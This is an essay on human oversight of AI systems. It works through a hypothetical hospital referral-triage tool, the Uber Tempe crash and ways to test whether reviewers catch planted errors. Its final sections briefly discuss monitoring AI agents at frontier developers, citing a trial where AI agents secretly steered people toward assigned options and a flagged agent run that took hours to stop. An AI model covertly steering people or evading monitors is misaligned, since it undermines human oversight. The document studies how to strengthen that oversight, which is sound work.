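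Anyone studying AI oversight should therefore interview the clinicians as well as the central AI team. The precedent also weakens the claim that organisations leave their overseers powerless, because some gave privacy staff real influence when under outside scrutiny. Still, the earlier evidence on owners' incentives and champions' lack of authority suggests that overseers are often powerless. Organisations face less outside pressure over AI oversight so far, since deployers' duties under the AI Act don't yet apply.

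### The moral crumple zone

A clinician with little control over an AI system can still be blamed for its failures. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person held responsible for a system she barely controls. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

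One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing, when in fact the reactor had too little. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and an indirect reading misled them. Managers had also put up with a faulty filter for weeks. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error".

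Elish also discusses the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night. Uber employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The timings come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

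| Seconds before impact | The car's automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, but never classifies her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Keeps tracking her without predicting her path | Still looking down as the car leaves a bend, where an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg |
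| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, and holds back from braking for one second, as designed | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Does not brake hard, because its design ruled out emergency braking that could only soften a crash | Begins to steer away |

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while GM's Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked hers. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests.

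Within days, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she might seek charges against the operator. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

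Vasquez probably had more than minimal control of the car. She had a brake and a steering wheel, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and still prevent the crash. She was also breaking a company rule against using a phone. Elish could not consider the NTSB's calculation because she had only its preliminary findings. The Three Mile Island operators fit Elish's definition better because their instruments gave them incorrect information.

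But Uber, not Vasquez, controlled how likely an operator was to stop paying attention. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB notes that operators tend to become more complacent the better an automated system works. The criminal law dealt only with Vasquez's responsibility for watching a show at work, and not with Uber's responsibility for a safety plan that depended on one unsupervised person never doing such a thing.

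Blame sometimes falls on the company rather than the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that investigators had already traced it to the software when the story became public, almost two years after the first overdose. The Dutch regulator likewise fined Uber, rather than its reviewers, for deactivating drivers' accounts.

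By Elish's reasoning, a clinician is most at risk of blame when an error becomes news quickly and the record shows that she approved it. A hospital could reduce that risk by recording how many letters she had to read that day and what the tool had shown her.

### Whether a human reviewer raises public trust

If human review makes people more willing to accept an AI system, a weak reviewer can do harm by reassuring them. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by psychologists and other researchers, finds strong evidence that oversight increases acceptance and much less evidence that it reduces risk. In a growing number of studies, people felt more comfortable with AI in areas such as medicine when a person was involved.

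People expect that person to prevent bad outcomes, consider their circumstances, explain the decision, listen to an appeal and answer for mistakes. The hospital could check each expectation. A patient may assume that the clinician can explain why the tool marked her letter as routine, when the clinician does not know. In-Mind calls the result unwarranted trust.

A human reviewer may make AI more acceptable without making it as trusted as a doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people medical advice and varied only its stated source. People rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI had been involved, even together with a physician, than when they believed it came from a physician alone. But the participants were judging imaginary cases, and real patients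 may not ask who sorted their letters.

Greater acceptance of an AI tool is a problem only if the review doesn't work. Patients whose clinicians catch the tool's errors are right to feel reassured. Green partly disagrees, because he thinks even perfect oversight would make it harder to oppose a system that is unjust in itself, such as police facial recognition. That is a serious objection to some uses of AI, but it has little force against a tool that sorts referral letters.

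### Institutional oversight inside a company

Green's remedy is "institutional oversight", which moves the main check to an agency's decision about whether to adopt a system. For high-stakes decisions, the agency would first have to justify the system in writing. Some uses would be forbidden. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests.

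| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm unproven** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm well tested** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Green warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse where a well-tested algorithm makes a routine decision, so he does not ask for more of it everywhere. The hospital's clinician did make the results worse, increasing the number of wrong marks from 20 to 57.

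If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would also need evidence that the people can perform their role. It would run experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners before adopting the system, and keep monitoring afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public meeting and the council's approval.

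He writes about governments but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. A company or a private hospital could easily use the written justification too. Before signing the contract, the head of outpatients would have to show that clinicians who use the tool make fewer serious errors than those who don't, and state in his own name that clinicians can catch the tool's mistakes. That would make it harder to blame a clinician later for failing at a task that nobody had shown to be possible.

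Democratic approval is harder to reproduce, because a company has no voters. Its board could approve the plan, but may want the savings. The central AI team may report to the director who chose the tool. A works council or a panel of patients would be more independent if it saw the test results and could reject the plan. When Article 26 of the AI Act applies, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but won't need their consent.

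Unless an approver can reject it, the justification could become another form that a department fills in, which is the outcome Edelman described. Green reports no trial of his remedy, so it hasn't yet met the standard of evidence he sets for human oversight.

### What the centre can't see

Any approval procedure also depends on somebody declaring the system. Suppose a secretary at the hospital starts pasting referral letters into a general-purpose chatbot and giving clinicians the summaries. There is no contract to review and no form to fill in, so the central AI team would probably be the last to learn about it. A champion at the next desk might know within a week.

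The strongest argument for local structures is that without people in the business units, the centre can govern only the systems on its list. The Stanford researchers put visibility ahead of control at LVMH for a similar reason. Green's procedure would also depend on what local staff know, such as that the scanner drops the second page.

Critics can accept all of this, since knowing about the secretary's chatbot doesn't stop it. The defenders' argument is a strong reason to keep champions and reporting channels, but it gives little reason to believe that they make a system safe.

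### Relying on technical limits

A third group would rely less on people, whether at the centre or in the units, and more on limits built into the technology. The Tempe crash supports their view. Volvo's simulations suggested that the car's own safety systems, which Uber had switched off, might have prevented the collision or made it less severe. A British research centre restaged the crash with a dummy, and an ordinary Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

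The hospital could use limits of this kind. It could set the software to mark a letter only after reading every page, and to send any letter that mentioned both weight loss and blood to a clinician as urgent, whatever the tool's mark. These rules would work equally well throughout an afternoon of eighty letters.

But designers have to foresee the danger. Uber's system could not anticipate pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although its operators regularly encountered them. Limits also produce false alarms. Uber's engineers had delayed emergency braking partly to keep the car from braking hard for hazards that weren't there. A rule about weight loss and blood would likewise send some patients with harmless conditions to urgent appointments.

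After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in each car, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB regarded each of these as a layer of protection in case another failed. In-Mind similarly describes human oversight as one layer among several and warns against expecting it to catch every risk the others miss.

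People also decide whether a technical limit stays in place. Uber had turned off the Volvo's braking system because the car's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other, and after the crash Uber solved the problem by changing the frequency of its own radar. If a manager at the hospital relaxed the rule about weight loss and blood to shorten the queue, somebody would still have to notice and be able to stop him.

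## How an organisation can test whether its oversight works

A hospital can test whether staff would notice a fault in its referral tool by staging a harmless one and watching what they do, before a real one harms a patient. This takes planning, whereas the software already produces an override rate, the share of the tool's marks that clinicians change, which seems to show the same thing.

### What the override rate leaves out

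Clinicians change some marks that are wrong and some that are right. If p is the share of marks the tool gets wrong, and H and F are the clinicians' hit rate and false-alarm rate, then

override rate = pH + (1 − p)F

The hospital sees only the total override rate, and many combinations of p, H and F produce the same rate. Each case below gives a rate of about 1%.

| Tool's error rate | Wrong marks caught | Right marks changed | Wrong marks left per 1,000 |
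|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | None | 0 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | None | 90 |
| 2% | None | About 1 in 100 | 30 |

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the model is good or the review is "ceremonial". Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 6% to 1% after an update, the tool may have improved or clinicians may have stopped reading its outputs.

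The rate is more useful for deciding where to look. If one clinician has changed nothing in 2,000 letters while her colleagues change 6% of theirs, the hospital should ask why. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the UK regulator ICO expects organisations to log each override with the reviewer's reasons. A senior clinician could use that log to judge how many of a week's 61 changes were right, but it wouldn't show errors nobody corrected.

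An independent estimate of the AI's error rate would help show how many errors reviewers miss. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which AI-written clinical summaries contained omissions in 3.45% of cases. If a hospital's summaries had the same omission rate and its staff corrected 1% of them, the staff would be missing at least 70% of the omissions.

Planting errors is a much quicker way for the hospital to test the hit rate than measuring it directly by having somebody re-read randomly chosen letters. With 2% of marks wrong, that person would have to read about 2,500 letters to find 50 errors, which would take more than 200 hours at five minutes a letter.

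### Fake weapons in airport baggage

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software then records whether the security officer spots it.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe several benefits of inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of baggage. Real weapons are rare, so the fakes keep screeners used to finding something. They also give screeners feedback and the airport a hit rate for each screener. Under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

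At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the fake images, and earlier studies found detection rates of about 80% to 90%. But some fakes were too easy to spot. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third unrealistic. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide it. The screeners judged 65% of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag.

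The researchers conclude that screeners' hit rate on fake weapons probably overestimates the share of real weapons they would catch. They still consider it a fair way to compare screeners, because those who do well on the fakes also do well on a separate certification test.

A bag either contains a gun or doesn't, but two good clinicians can disagree about whether a letter is urgent. The hospital would therefore have to plant only letters on which several specialists agree. That would leave out the hardest cases, so its hit rate would probably be too high as well.

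### Fifty planted letters

Suppose the hospital plants 50 letters with wrong marks, five a week for ten weeks, and its clinicians catch 30. That is a hit rate of 60%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. If the hospital planted 200 letters and clinicians caught 120, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

The hospital couldn't use this test to rank its clinicians. If ten clinicians shared the work, each would see about five planted letters, and the interval for one who caught three would run from 23% to 88%.

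An average of 60% can also hide a low detection rate for the errors that matter most. Suppose 25 of the planted letters are routine cases marked urgent, and 25 are urgent cases marked routine. The clinicians might catch 24 of the first kind, because urgent appointments are scarce and they check who gets one, but only 6 of the second. The ICO describes a similar split in recruitment, where a hiring manager may weigh a successful candidate's application carefully but reject another with a click because of a low score. The hospital should therefore report the detection rate for each kind of error separately.

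Planting five letters a week raises the number of wrong marks from 20 to 25 in about 1,000, which clinicians would hardly notice. If the hospital planted all 50 in one week, wrong marks would be more than three times as common as usual. People are better at finding things they see often, so the measured hit rate would probably be too high.

The clinicians also need to work under their usual conditions during the test. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up one line of a company's accounts caught a third of the seeded errors, and with nine lookups it caught all of them. People may not behave the same way, but a clinician will probably catch more errors with ten minutes to check a letter than with two. Some of the planted letters should therefore arrive late on a busy afternoon.

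An organisation can't easily tell whether planted errors resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test without omissions would have made the systems look better. The hospital could plant copies of mistakes its tool has actually made, including letters that lost their second page.

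Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the hospital's 50 letters wouldn't either. Measuring them would require senior clinicians to re-read the marks that reviewers changed on real letters.

When a clinician misses a planted letter, the hospital should find out why, since the remedy depends on the cause. Gaube and colleagues suggest checking whether she had the relevant information, noticed it, and interpreted it correctly.

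### Keeping planted letters away from patients

The hospital should run the test on letters for invented patients, or on old letters from people who have finished treatment, with the identifying details changed. If it put a wrong mark on a current patient's letter and the clinician missed it, the test would delay that patient's care.

The software can give each planted letter a label that clinicians can't see and stop processing the letter just before booking. It should record which appointment it would have booked, because a correction doesn't always take effect. If clinicians corrected 30 of the 50 wrong marks but six of those corrections would not have changed the booking, oversight fixed only 24 errors, or 48%.

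An invented patient can cause trouble before the booking stage too. A clinician might phone the family doctor named in the letter, or hold an urgent appointment that a real patient needs. So as soon as she has decided, the software should tell her that the letter was planted, which also gives her feedback. Somebody should account for all planted letters before the day's bookings go out, and remove them from the waiting-time figures and from any data that the provider uses to retrain the tool.

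### Switching the tool off on purpose

The head of outpatients may have the power to suspend the tool but not know how long it would take. The hospital can find out by running a drill. An auditor tells him that the tool seems to be marking cancer letters as routine, then records when he decides to stop it, when it stops, when staff put its recent bookings on hold, and when clinicians start reading letters by hand. About 25 letters arrive each working hour, so a three-hour delay would expose about 75 more patients to the fault.

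A full drill would take clinicians about 10 extra hours, because they would have to read a day's letters by hand. The hospital could therefore start by talking through the steps in a meeting, then suspend the tool for one practice that sends eight letters a day. Once that works, it could bring in extra clinicians and switch the tool off for everyone. It should also hold a drill while the head of outpatients is on leave, to see whether his deputy knows what to do.

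The fallback also needs checking, because clinicians may have become slower at reading letters unaided. The hospital can time them and have a second reader check for anything they miss. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long to use the fallback while developers repair the system, and keeping the option of a partly or fully manual process.

The hospital should check what the head of outpatients did each time the tool's errors passed the agreed level for switching it off. A drill can't show whether he would accept the real backlog and bad month of waiting times that switching it off could cause.

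### What a champion changes

The hospital could count the concerns its champion, the nurse, raises and the decisions that change as a result. Suppose in six months she raises 14 concerns, gets an answer to nine, and sees four decisions change. The five unanswered concerns are the most worrying, because a refusal with good reasons at least shows that somebody considered the problem.

These counts depend partly on the head of outpatients, who makes many of the decisions. Low counts are also hard to interpret. A nurse may raise no concerns because her clinic is careful, or because her colleagues have stopped telling her about problems.

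Comparing her list with the other tests' results would help to tell the two apart. If the planted letters show that clinicians have been skipping page two for months and she never mentioned it, the hospital should ask whether she knew and whether she felt safe saying so. It could also survey clinicians anonymously about who they last told about a problem with the tool and what happened next. It should not plant false confessions among her colleagues to see whether she passes them on, because she would lose the trust that makes her useful.

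### Timing reports and finding the missing ones

For each incident, the hospital should record when it happened, when somebody noticed, when the head of outpatients heard about it, and when a fix took effect. It needs all four times because a problem can be noticed quickly and still take a long time to fix. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent's run 2.5 hours after that, so most of the delay came after the review began.

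The hospital can test part of the reporting chain without waiting for an incident. On a Friday evening, an auditor could submit a report clearly labelled as a test and time how long it takes to reach somebody who can suspend the tool.

The average time to detect an incident includes only the incidents that somebody noticed. A hospital that finds a few obvious failures within a day and never finds the rest will have a short average. It therefore needs a search that doesn't depend on reports, such as a monthly check of newly diagnosed cancer patients' files.

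Suppose that check finds 20 patients whose care was late because of a wrong mark, and staff had reported only 3 of those cases, or 15%. If staff filed 12 valid reports of such delays that year, for all conditions, the true number was probably nearer 80 (12 ÷ 0.15). With only 20 cases in the sample, it could plausibly be from about 33 to 230. The estimate assumes that staff report delayed cancer cases at about the same rate as other delays. If they report cancer cases at a higher rate, the true number is higher.

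### Who should run the tests

The head of outpatients shouldn't run these tests alone, because he would be choosing the day and assessing his own work. The hospital's internal auditors are independent of him, but they probably can't write a convincing referral letter. Clinicians from another department could write the letters and the central AI team could insert them, while the auditors keep the answers and report the results to the board. The provider can supply examples of past mistakes, but it has an interest in a good score.

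An outside tester would also be independent of the hospital's managers. Pistillo and colleagues want third parties or government assessors to check what AI developers report about their own oversight. Their employer, Apollo Research, might benefit from such a rule because it tests developers' monitoring systems, but that doesn't weaken the case for independence.

Clinicians should know that the hospital plants test letters, though not when, and that nobody will face discipline for missing one. If they discover the tests by accident, they may start looking for traps instead of reading for the patient's sake.

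### How people game the measures

Suppose managers set a target of catching 80% of planted errors. Clinicians could reach it by becoming more suspicious, but if their sensitivity (d′) stayed at 1.9, their false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 15%. Each week they would correct 16 of the 20 real errors, up from 12, but wrongly change about 142 correct marks, up from 49. The test would show a big improvement even though wrong marks after review would rise from 57 to about 146 a week.

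Staff can game every other measure too. Clinicians with an override quota can meet it by changing marks that make no difference. The head of outpatients can hold his drill in a quiet week with extra staff on duty, or close reports before the fix works. The nurse can report one concern as three.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a target for English ambulance services to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that about a third of the services had "corrected" their recorded times to meet it.

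The hospital can make its measures harder to game by pairing each one with another that tends to worsen when the first is gamed. It could publish the hit rate only with the false-alarm rate, and the time taken to close reports only with the number that staff had to reopen. It could also keep the results out of appraisals, though managers would then have less reason to improve them.

### Recent proposals, and what anyone has tried

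Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to replace the claim that a human is in the loop with "explicit tests of reviewing power". These would check whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge for themselves. They suggest indicators such as review time per case, the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch, escalations, near-miss reports, and the time needed to detect and recover from a failure.

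The paper also recommends fault injection, or introducing a controlled fault into a realistic workflow to see whether the organisation notices, contains and repairs it. The hospital could drop the second page from a batch of invented letters and see whether anybody traces the problem to the scanner. This would test the clinician, the nurse, the head of outpatients and the reporting channel together, including how well information passes between them. The paper is a perspective piece and describes its indicators as illustrative, not universally validated.

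Pistillo and colleagues write about AI developers that use their own agents for research, where software monitors the agents and people review only a tiny share of the activity. They propose planting flaws across all the activity and counting how many get past both the software and the people. The same method would suit a hospital that let software choose which letters its clinicians see. If the software sent clinicians 35 of 50 planted errors and they caught 30, the clinicians would have caught 86% of the errors they saw, but the hospital would have caught only 60% of those planted.

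They would also give managers deliberately flawed proposals written by AI and count how many the managers reject. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. In such a test, the head of outpatients might receive an AI-written case for extending the tool to children's referrals, with a serious error in the safety figures.

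| Test | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|
| Seeded errors for people who check AI outputs | Studies with physicians and with software testers |
| Seeded errors for staff who work behind AI monitors | Proposed; Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test |
| Flawed proposals for managers | Proposed by Pistillo and colleagues |
| Suspension drills | Kasneci and Kasneci recommend incident drills, and the ICO suggests fallbacks; neither gives results |
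| Timing each step of the response | OpenAI has released timings for real incidents |
| Sampling for unreported incidents | US investigators have done it for medical harm in general |
| Counting a champion's concerns and results | Not among the measures that Kasneci and Kasneci or the ICO suggest |

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They did roughly as badly on omissions as on factual mistakes. Anthropic's paid testers caught an even smaller share of the dangerous commands planted among their permission prompts. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, so a hospital that planted errors in its clinicians' ordinary work would learn something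 it can't learn from these experiments.

Gaube and colleagues consider how to evaluate oversight an unsolved problem. Legal requirements are hard to turn into measurable criteria, and standard methods may not suit a system of people, software and an organisation. They also ask what should happen where meaningful oversight proves impossible.

The hospital should settle that question before it plants the first letter. It might decide to stop using the tool if clinicians catch fewer than half of the planted errors, and to resume only when they can do better. Catching 30 out of 50 would not clearly pass, because the true rate could be as low as 46%. Green demands evidence before adoption, which suggests that the hospital should treat such a result as a failure until a larger test shows otherwise.
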